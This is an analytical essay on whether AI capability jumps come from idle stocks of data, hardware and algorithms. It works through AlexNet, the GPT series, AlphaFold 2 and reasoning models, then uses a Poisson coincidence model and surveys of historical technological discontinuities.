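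| Overlapping the regions that the network summarises | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower |
| Keeping all the middle layers, instead of removing one | Error on the first guess about 2 points lower |
| ReLU instead of an older kind of unit | Training six times as fast on a small network |
| Dropout | Much less memorising, but about twice as many training steps |

The three measured improvements in top-5 error add up to 2.7 points, but AlexNet beat the runner-up by almost ten. Most of its advantage therefore came from things these tests didn't isolate, above all letting a large network learn its own description of an image. The tests also removed parts from a finished system, so they have the same weakness as the tests of the Retro Transformer.

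The gains from ReLU and graphics cards should roughly multiply, because ReLU reduces the number of training steps and the cards reduce the time per step. If both figures applied to AlexNet, training it without either would have taken 5.5 × 6 × 60 days, or more than five years. Dropout requires extra computation but helps a model learn more from a limited dataset, so it complements hardware and partly substitutes for data, like the ensembles that Kim and colleagues tested.

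*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* allows a rough estimate of how computation and data traded off at AlexNet's level. For 2012, its fitted formula for accuracy on the first guess is:

accuracy = σ(0.889 + 0.154 × ln c) × σ(1.783 + 0.063 × ln d)

Here c is the training computation and d is the number of photographs, each as a multiple of AlexNet's. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. We calculated the accuracies below from the full formula.

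| Computation | Photographs | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as AlexNet | Same as AlexNet | 61% |
| One tenth | Same | 54% |
| Same | One tenth | 59% |
| One tenth | One tenth | 53% |
| One sixtieth | Same | 48% |
| Same | One sixtieth | 58% |

The best older method had an accuracy of about 54% on the 2010 photographs. By this estimate, a network with a tenth of AlexNet's computation would only have matched it, and one limited to the speed of ordinary processors would have been less accurate. Using 1.7 times the computation could have made up for having only a tenth of the photographs, but no realistic amount of data could have made up for having only a tenth of the computation.

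The formula also gives an interaction ratio, which is the combined gain divided by the product of the separate gains. Gains are measured as equivalent multiples of computation. For a laboratory that starts with a tenth of AlexNet's computation and a tenth of its photographs, ten times the computation is a gain of 10 by definition, and ten times the photographs is a gain of about 1.5. Both together are a gain of 16.6, so the ratio is 1.1, close to the 1 that exact multiplication would give.

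I trust the part about data least. One sixtieth of the training set is about 21,000 photographs, or 21 per category, and it's hard to believe that a network that overfitted 1.2 million photographs would lose only three points of accuracy with so few. The researchers say their sample of models doesn't determine the effect of data well. If very small datasets reduce accuracy much more than the formula suggests, the true ratio could be higher. Like Ho and colleagues' equation, the formula can't be used to test whether gains from algorithms and computation multiply.

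In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 convolutional network that read handwritten digits, and added later techniques such as ReLU and dropout. He cut its error by more than half with no additional data or computation. This suggests that some of the methods in AlexNet would have been useful with the data and computing power of the 1980s, so slow computers don't fully explain the delay in finding them.

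### Whether AlexNet was a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years, the threshold for this test. The size of the jump depended on how the analysis measured error:

- **Error rate:** 3 years of earlier progress
- **Logarithm of the error rate:** 4 years
- **1 ÷ error rate:** 6 years

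The first figure can be reproduced from the error rates, which fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, a 9.4-point drop would take 3.9 years, 2.9 more than it actually took. AI Impacts considered the other two measures more plausible, because cutting error from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%.

On the first measure, even a perfect program could not have made a ten-year jump. That would have required eleven years of progress in one year, which meant cutting the error by 26.4 points, and the 2011 winner's error was only 25.8%. A ten-year jump would have required cutting the error to about 9.7% on the logarithmic measure and about 13.3% on the third.

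The result also depends heavily on the 2011 winner, because the trend before AlexNet has only two points. If that winner's error rate had been 27.3% instead of 25.8%, progress would have looked much slower, and AlexNet's improvement would have equalled 11 years of progress at the earlier rate instead of 3. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". A longer series would have to include other contests, such as Pascal VOC, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates from 2005. But Pascal VOC had only 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010, so its scores aren't comparable with ImageNet's.

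The contest also changed slightly from year to year. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Using the 2010 photographs throughout avoids this problem. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a summary with the same title as the original paper, gives AlexNet's error on them as 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best earlier method. If the earlier method counts as the state of the art in 2011, the jump in the error rate is 2.5 years. The abstract on the conference's website gives AlexNet's error as 18.9%, which would reduce the jump to 1.7 years.

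Later results suggest that 2012 was mainly the start of faster progress. AlexNet cut the winning error rate by 36%, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 made larger proportional cuts. Most entrants switched to deep convolutional networks in 2013, when 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined. AI Impacts' measure treats AlexNet as a single jump from the old trend, so it can't capture a lasting change in the rate of progress.

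### How much was chance

Timothy B. Lee's 2024 history in Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, follows three people who each pursued an unpopular idea. Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet despite scepticism from colleagues, and her team was hardly thinking about neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, kept working on neural networks while many researchers moved to other methods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened its graphics cards to general programming, hoping to expand the market for scientific computing. Li has since described AlexNet as the first time that neural networks, big data and graphics cards came together.

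These accounts support the idea that the stocks grew for separate reasons. Li published her dataset within about two years of Nvidia opening its graphics cards to general-purpose programming. That timing was partly luck, but it isn't a remarkable coincidence. In the earlier calculation with three independent dates over thirty years, two of them fell within two years of each other 35% of the time.

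The contest helped bring the inputs together, though, by inviting anyone with a promising method to try it on ImageNet. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who doubted neural networks, had told Hinton that he would need results on the realistic images the field used. Sutskever then realised that Krizhevsky's code could handle ImageNet. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes the contest as a catalyst and test bed for the new methods, not their cause.

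If Krizhevsky had chosen a different project, the older methods would have won in 2012 with an error of about 26%. Another group would probably have entered a similar network within a year or two, since Ciresan's group had the same graphics cards and a winning method, and many teams could build such networks by 2013. Chance therefore strongly affected who won and in which year, but probably had little effect on whether such a network won in the early 2010s. The more important accident was that nobody had built a dataset like ImageNet earlier. If a large public dataset had existed in 2005, researchers might have improved their networks gradually as graphics cards got faster, and the contest results might never have shown a jump.

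### Five years on the same million photographs

If the three inputs caused one another, AlexNet's success should have led people to build much larger datasets. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, found that it hadn't. Graphics cards became faster and networks larger, but even networks with 101 layers learned from the same million or so photographs. The paper's main explanation was that no larger collection with human-checked labels existed.

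Google had a larger collection of 300 million automatically labeled images, though about 20% of the labels were wrong. Sun and colleagues used it to train a 101-layer network, which took two months on 50 graphics cards for only four passes through the data. They then trained the network further on other tasks. It scored 36.7 on a standard test of finding objects in images, while the same design trained on ImageNet scored 34.3. When they tried 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images.

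Larger networks gained more from the additional images. A network with 50 layers improved by 1.87 points, and one with 152 layers improved by 3 points. An earlier study had found that performance levelled off with 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues thought this was mainly because it used smaller networks, including AlexNet. More data and larger networks were therefore complements, at least when gains are measured in points on this test.

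Even so, researchers made a great deal of progress without more data. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the winning error on ImageNet fell to 2.25% by 2017, well below a trained person's error of about 5%. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* attributes about 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to a 50-layer ResNet to better algorithms, 35% to more computation and none to data. AlexNet had learned only part of what a network could learn from ImageNet. Its size was one reason. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote in 2012 that the memory of their graphics cards and the training time they would tolerate limited how large they could make it. Over the next five years, researchers used the rest of the data overhang as their cards and networks improved.

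## Language models, protein folding and reasoning models

Vision researchers worked with ImageNet's photographs for five years after AlexNet. Meanwhile, data that image classifiers could not use was accumulating, such as web text, measured protein structures, and mathematics problems with known answers. Developers made serious use of all three between 2018 and 2024. People were already recording performance scores in each area, so we can check whether progress jumped.

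### From the Transformer to GPT-3

Google researchers published the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. They trained their largest translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics cards.

Far more text and hardware already existed when the Transformer appeared in 2017. The Common Crawl archive of web pages had been growing since 2008. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, by OpenAI's estimate. That is half of what GPT-3 took less than three years later, so a rich laboratory could have afforded a language model of nearly GPT-3's scale in 2017. OpenAI instead reached that scale in three steps.

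| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Main source of text | 7,000 unpublished books | Web pages linked from Reddit | Filtered Common Crawl pages |
| Tokens in the collection | About 1 billion | About 9 billion | About 500 billion |
| Tokens processed in training | About 100 billion | Not published | 300 billion |
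| Training computation (FLOP) | 8 × 10¹⁹ | About 10²¹ (outside estimate) | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Training computation grew almost 4,000-fold in the 23 months between GPT-1 and GPT-3, while the largest training runs have typically grown about 5-fold a year. Language models were catching up with the amount of computation that game-playing programs already used. Most of the additional computation went into larger models, since GPT-3 processed only three times as many tokens as GPT-1. The web mainly let OpenAI train on new text instead of repeating the same text. GPT-1 had gone through the same books about a hundred times, while GPT-3 saw less than half of its Common Crawl text.

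The GPT-1 paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, partly compares the effects of method and data. The full system averaged 74.7 points on a set of language tasks. With an LSTM instead of the Transformer it averaged 69.1, and without the initial training on books it averaged 59.9. At that size, the books mattered more than the network design. Calculating an interaction ratio would also require the score of an LSTM without the books, which the paper doesn't give.

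The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how model size and text combined. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, a hundred passes over a text help only about as much as one pass over 16 times as much new text, so GPT-1's billion tokens count as 16 billion. Compared with GPT-1, GPT-3's size alone is then equivalent to using about 110 times as much computation, its text alone to 6 times as much, and both together to 11,000 times as much, which gives an interaction ratio of about 16. The ratio could be higher, because a model of GPT-3's size would probably have memorised GPT-1's 7,000 books and gained less from its size than the law predicts.

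The two inputs were therefore strong complements, but they didn't come into use at once. Nvidia trained a Transformer with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in early 2020. Results on LAMBADA, a test in which a program guesses the last word of a passage, rose along with them:

- **2018, best earlier method:** 59.2%
- **February 2019, GPT-2:** 63.2%
- **September 2019, Nvidia's model:** 66.5%
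- **February 2020, Microsoft's model:** 68.0%
- **May 2020, GPT-3:** 76.2%, or 86.4% after seeing a few worked examples

The best score rose 4.8 points in the year between GPT-2 and Microsoft's model. At that rate, GPT-3's first result is a jump of about 1.4 years and its second a jump of about 3.5 years. The second comparison overstates GPT-3's gain, because the examples also showed it that the answer should be a single word.

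A single method did let developers use both the data and hardware overhangs, but this took three years. The pace probably depended on funding and on doubts about scaling. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019, and the scaling laws that Kaplan's team published in January 2020 gave OpenAI a numerical reason to expect a much larger model to be worth its cost. The series of increasingly large models fits Christiano's argument about weaker versions.

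### AlphaFold 2 and the protein databases

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, entrants to a contest called CASP predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of the chain a prediction puts close to its true position.

In the CASP protein structure prediction contest, the best group's median score on the hardest proteins was roughly 40 in 2016. On those proteins, DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored 58.9 at CASP13 in 2018, ahead of 52.5 for the next group, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 at CASP14 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median over all proteins was 92.4, and the contest's organisers consider about 90 comparable with laboratory measurements.

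Two stocks of protein data had built up for reasons unrelated to AI. Biologists had been depositing measured structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and it held about 170,000 by 2020. They had also collected billions of protein sequences whose shapes nobody had measured, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so a program that compares enough related sequences can work out which parts are close together.

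AlphaFold's training hardware was modest. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports training on 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about eleven days. That comes to roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

The first AlphaFold had already learned from both kinds of data, using a convolutional network to estimate the distances between amino acids. The main change by 2020 was the method. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, the Transformer's central operation, to pass information between related sequences and pairs of positions, and it produces the protein's shape directly.

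Jumper and colleagues measured the contribution of many parts by removing them:

- **Related sequences.** Accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, but having more than about 100 brought only small further gains.
- **Unlabelled sequences.** The researchers had an early version predict about 350,000 unknown structures, then trained the final network partly on the confident predictions. This improved accuracy.
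- **Known structures as templates.** Accuracy barely changed when the network couldn't consult the measured shapes of similar proteins.
- **Two parts of the method.** One part works directly with positions in space, and the other feeds the network's output back in for another round. Removing either one did limited damage, but removing both did a great deal. Each can apparently do some of the other's work, so they are partial substitutes.

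None of these tests varied the hardware or the number of structures used for training. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later varied the number of structures with OpenFold, their reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. They found that early in training, 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the full set, gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set. The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 entries around 1999, although those proteins were less varied than a random sample from 2020. There may therefore have been enough structures for about twenty years before anyone had a method that could use them this well.

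The estimated size of the jump depends on which earlier trend it is compared with, as it did for AlexNet. The best median score rose by about 19 points from 2016 to 2018 and by 28 from 2018 to 2020. At the earlier rate, 28 points would have taken three years instead of two, so the jump equals only one extra year of progress. If the trend is instead a constant percentage reduction each year in the distance to a perfect score, the jump equals about four years. But the best groups had made little progress on the hardest proteins in the decade before 2018, and compared with that decade, both versions of AlphaFold look like very large discontinuities.

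AlphaFold 2 also left little room for improvement on this test, so progress could hardly have sped up afterwards. Other groups soon caught up. In July 2021, David Baker's laboratory in Seattle published RoseTTAFold, a similar network that was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2.

### Training models to reason

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

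Most of what this kind of training requires was already available. Ronald Williams published a basic form of reinforcement learning for neural networks in 1992. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released 12,500 competition mathematics problems with answers in 2021. Companies that ran language models could have generated much longer answers, at a higher price. The last requirement was a base model that could already solve some of the problems, because the training reinforces correct answers and can't work if the model never produces any. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably met that condition, and o1 followed 18 months later.

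The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own reasoning model in January 2025. Reinforcement learning with simple rewards, mainly for correct answers, raised its large base model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. A model with 32 billion parameters reached only 47% after similar training. This suggests that stronger base models gain more, but we can't calculate a ratio without the smaller model's starting score.

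Base models seem to have had considerable unused ability. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave smaller open models many attempts at each problem and found that the base versions eventually solved at least as many problems as the versions trained to reason. The training mostly helped these models reliably solve problems they could already solve occasionally. Longer training on larger models might also add new abilities.

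Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, used the scores of earlier GPT models to estimate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. The gain was about 9-fold on a test of difficult science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, it ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 10-fold gain equals about ten months of ordinary progress.

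The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues gives a somewhat higher figure. On it, o1 scores 2.28 and GPT-4o scores 1.77. At the rate they measured for Llama models, that difference corresponds to a factor of about 21, or just over a year of ordinary progress. GPT-4.5, a later model without reasoning training, scores 2.09, below o1, although OpenAI had probably trained it with much more computation than GPT-4o.

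Part of this gain requires extra computation for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, produced 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking, so if the total is 10-fold, each part contributes a factor of about 3.2. This split doesn't give an interaction ratio, because they had no result for the older model thinking at the same length without the new training.

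### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rescales Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose by almost 90%, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, and the best-fitting date for the change was 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for that date ends on 19 August, several weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview.

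Reasoning models could still have caused the change, even though they arrived after its estimated date. The two lines in the analysis had to meet, so they couldn't represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose more steeply, the best-fitting connected lines would bend before September to make up for the missing jump.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from September 2026, fitted reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. The best scores rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The two lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, so an estimated bend in April is compatible with a jump in September.

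On the day of o1-preview's release, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, close to the ten months implied by Ho and Berg's central estimate. The two figures aren't fully independent, because both use early reasoning models' results on public tests. The ranges around the lines also overlap, so the jump could have been much smaller or larger.

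By June 2026, the trend line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the older trend would have been. Only a quarter of that difference came from the initial jump, and the rest came from the steeper slope.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. The analysts fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted later ones. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three measures:

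1. the ECI
2. an index of mathematics tests
3. the time horizon, which the testing group METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time

On these three measures, performance jumped with reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the results well, so the speed-up may have been gradual. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning tasks, with no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change.

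The faster pace had not faded by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The fitted line would have predicted 168, with a range from about 164 to 174, so the new model was about five months ahead of the trend. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, which could shift scores slightly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

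### Rival explanations for the faster slope

Laboratories used more reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and used more computation on each answer, all at about the same time. The trend data therefore can't separate the effects of these changes.

One explanation for the steeper slope is that reasoning training started small and had room to grow. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation for this stage in o3 as in o1, released only months earlier. A laboratory can repeat such increases quickly while the stage takes a small share of its chips, but not once the share is large. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* covers Epoch AI's analysis of this limit. If so, laboratories are using up a hardware overhang, and progress should slow when it's gone. The results up to November 2026 don't yet show a slowdown, so either the overhang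 was larger than expected or something else is now driving progress.

Better data is another possible explanation. Epoch AI argued in its newsletter in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and that better data was a more likely reason than methods that depend on scale. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The effects of better practice tasks and better reasoning training are hard to separate, because each is of little use without the other.

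AI systems may also have begun to speed up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. The speedup from AI assistance also came too late to explain the change in 2024.

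The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Most of the tests cover mathematics and programming, where models are easiest to train because programs can check their answers. Ho and Berg found almost no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the tests they examined, and little gain on guessing where a photograph was taken or on creative writing. *General capability*, a forum post, argues that the size of a point on the ECI depends on the statistical model behind it, and that people design tests around what current models can do. If so, a change from 6 to 14 points a year needn't mean that ability is growing more than twice as fast.

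Evidence from real work is mixed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Benchmarks may well exaggerate how much AI can do in a workplace, but the rapid improvement they show seems to be real.

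There is therefore good evidence that progress on tasks with checkable answers has been faster since 2024. Reasoning training probably explains the initial jump and much of the speedup in the first year. The causes of the pace in 2026 are much less certain.

### The three cases compared

The table gives the date when a well-funded laboratory could first have obtained enough of each input. These dates involve judgement, especially for protein structures and base models.

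| Case | Idle stock | Trigger | Years between first and last input | Jump or slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2018–2020 | Web text and accelerator clusters | The Transformer | 9 (2008 to 2017) | A steep climb over three years, with a jump of 1.4 to 3.5 years at GPT-3 on one test |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Protein structures and sequences | A network built around attention | About 21 (1999 to 2020) | A jump of 1 to 4 years on the recent trend, then little room to improve |
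| Reasoning models, from 2024 | Unused ability in base models, checkable problems and spare inference computation | Large-scale reinforcement learning | 31 (1992 to 2023) | A jump of about 9 months, then a slope about twice as steep |

In none of these cases do all the inputs fall within a five-year limit. The last row comes close only if reinforcement learning is dated to 2017, when OpenAI published a more stable version. The cases fit Yudkowsky's argument about a missing piece better than they fit a coincidence, because in each one a late input made older ones useful. The resulting jumps are much smaller than he expected, equal to at most about four years of progress on recent trends.

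The cases also aren't independent. AlphaFold 2 used the attention mechanism from the Transformer, and reasoning models needed the strong base models that developers built by scaling up GPT-3's approach. Part of the overhang that reinforcement learning released in 2024 therefore didn't exist in 2020 and came from the release of an earlier overhang.

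## How often releases should coincide by chance

In most of the cases from AlexNet to reasoning models, a later input made older ones useful. To tell whether inputs come into use together more often than by chance, we need to know how often large releases would coincide if they were independent. Nobody has measured how often large releases happen, so the rates in the following model are invented, but the model still shows which assumptions matter most.

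### A model of independent releases

Suppose that large releases of hardware, algorithms and data each happen at random about once in ten years, independently of one another. Releases coincide if all three kinds occur within one year. *Coincidences in Poisson Patterns* (1957) used a similar definition for particles that reach a Geiger counter too close together for it to count both.

Let r be the number of large releases of each kind per year, here 0.1, and let w be the window in years, here 1. Hardware releases happen r times a year. The chance that an algorithm release follows one of them within the window is about r × w, so this sequence happens r × r × w times a year. The opposite order is equally common, which gives:

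rate for a given pair = 2 × r² × w = 2 × 0.1² × 1 = 0.02 a year

Hardware and algorithms therefore coincide about once in 50 years. There are three possible pairs, so some pair coincides about once in 17 years.

For all three to coincide, any of the three kinds can come first, and both of the others must follow within the window. The chance of that is about (r × w)², so:

rate for all three = 3 × r³ × w² = 3 × 0.1³ × 1² = 0.003 a year

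That is about once in 330 years. At this rate, the chance of at least one three-way coincidence between 2012 and 2026 is about 4%.

Physicists have used this formula for decades. They connect several particle detectors and ignore any signal that doesn't appear in all of them, then use the formula to estimate how often unrelated signals still overlap by chance. *A simple model for multiple coincidence SiPM dark noise* (Bocci, 2024) gives the general form for k detectors as k × w^(k−1) × r^k and traces it to papers from 1938 and 1944.

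The table shows the average time between coincidences under other assumptions.

| Large releases of each kind | Window | A given pair | Any pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 6 months | 100 years | 33 years | 1,330 years |
| Once in 10 years | 1 year | 50 years | 17 years | 330 years |
| Once in 10 years | 2 years | 25 years | 8 years | 83 years |
| Once in 10 years | 5 years | 10 years | 3 years | 13 years |
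| Once in 5 years | 1 year | 13 years | 4 years | 42 years |
| Once in 20 years | 1 year | 200 years | 67 years | 2,700 years |

Doubling the window makes three-way coincidences four times as common, and doubling the release rate makes them eight times as common. The five-year row somewhat overstates how often separate episodes occur, because the formula counts every trio and one release can belong to several.

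The rate of chance coincidences also depends on how finely we divide the inputs. Bocci's light sensor had about a thousand elements, any of which could fire by mistake, so he multiplied the rate by the number of ways to choose k of them. Suppose we split hardware, algorithms and data into ten separate stocks, such as memory chips, network designs and web text, each with a large release once in ten years. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, so some trio would coincide about 0.36 times a year, or about once every three years. Someone who picks the three inputs afterwards will therefore rarely wait long for a coincidence.

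### Adding a common trigger

Releases may not be independent, since a new algorithm can make idle chips and text useful. Suppose each large algorithmic advance has a 50% chance of releasing the hardware stock and a separate 50% chance of releasing the data stock, both almost immediately. Then all three would be released together 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 times a year, or about once in 40 years. This is about eight times as often as if the releases were independent.

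This result depends heavily on the trigger causing the releases immediately. OpenAI took three years after the Transformer to reach GPT-3. If each triggered release takes three years on average, with the same kind of random waiting time as in the earlier discovery formula, only 28% happen within the first year. The trigger then brings all three together within a year only about once in 500 years, which is less often than chance alone. A shared trigger can make it very likely that several stocks are eventually used without making it likely that they are used at the same time.

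### How often other technologies jump

Past advances give a rough check on whether releases of this size happen once in ten years or much less often. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is the largest survey of sudden advances in technology. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess ratings. It found 88 jumps that each equalled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 that equalled at least a hundred years. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends.

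Many of the jumps are doubtful because the earlier trend was noisy or short. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events as producing a jump of more than a century that was clearly outside the old trend, and it discusses what might have caused each one.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
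| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A working cable after the first had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A weapon built to frighten a city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft finally had enough range |
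| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of design and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile needs great speed to travel that far |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

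Nuclear weapons are the best example of several inputs arriving together. A participant in the LessWrong thread *observed patterns around major technological advancements* pointed out that engineers also had to scale up uranium and plutonium production, so the physics alone doesn't explain how suddenly the weapons appeared. But governments paid for that production because physicists had discovered fission, so the timing looks much more like the result of a common trigger than a coincidence.

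The first non-stop transatlantic flight resembles an overhang. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aircraft kept getting faster but couldn't fly far enough, so this progress didn't appear in the record for crossing the ocean. When an aircraft finally had the range in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Gaining enough range released sixteen years of improvement in speed, as in Yudkowsky's argument.

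Two of the ten events are linked, because the *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable. Grace thought it unlikely that one jump had caused the other, because the first cable hadn't needed such a large ship. She suggested that the period may have been unusually good for ambitious projects by individual dreamers. Apart from nuclear weapons, and perhaps the bridge, none of the ten clearly needed several new inputs at once.

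### What base rate the survey supports

On average, each trend had a clear jump of more than a century's progress about once every thousand years. If releases of each AI input were that rare and independent, all three would coincide within a year about once in 330 million years. The comparison is loose, because the survey measured the performance of finished technologies, not the use of their inputs. But it shows that three enormous releases can't plausibly coincide by chance, so anyone who expects them to needs to propose a common cause.

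Even 0.001 is probably too high for an average technology. AI Impacts (2019) was looking for jumps when it collected its roughly ninety suggestions, partly through a bounty and by searching for abrupt-looking graphs. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. Its author judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 12 of them a big one. He guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends in the survey. For technologies that had a big jump, he estimated a rate of about 1% a year since 1750. Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts survey replied that this seemed reasonable but might be too high. The survey had covered eight of the 50 and found clear large jumps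 in three, but some of the eight were broad fields with many chances to jump, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

At a rate of 1% a year for each input, three independent releases would coincide about once in 330,000 years. The post's author raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having a large, clear jump, at about 2% a year if it does. He based this on forecasting experience rather than deriving it from the data.

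Only two of the survey's 38 trends, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, concerned AI, and neither jumped by ten years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) nevertheless uses the survey as a base rate and concludes that large jumps are rare in fields where people work hard to improve performance. It also argues that when progress depends on several partly unrelated problems, and progress on one can substitute for progress on another, a sudden advance in one has less effect on the total. The paper allows for an exception if a new paradigm creates an entirely different set of problems.

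### Technologies that resumed after a pause

The survey could miss some overhangs, because its measure subtracts the years in which nothing happened. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day, the survey records no discontinuity. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern because people worry that a temporary ban on AI development would let cheap hardware build up and cause a rush afterwards.

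Heninger went through several hundred graphs, using the survey's cases and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly records costs and production. He looked for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the old trend as people used better inputs, but he found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Few people were spending much money on very fast cars, so the jet technology may have gone unused for longer than it would have in an industry with large profits.

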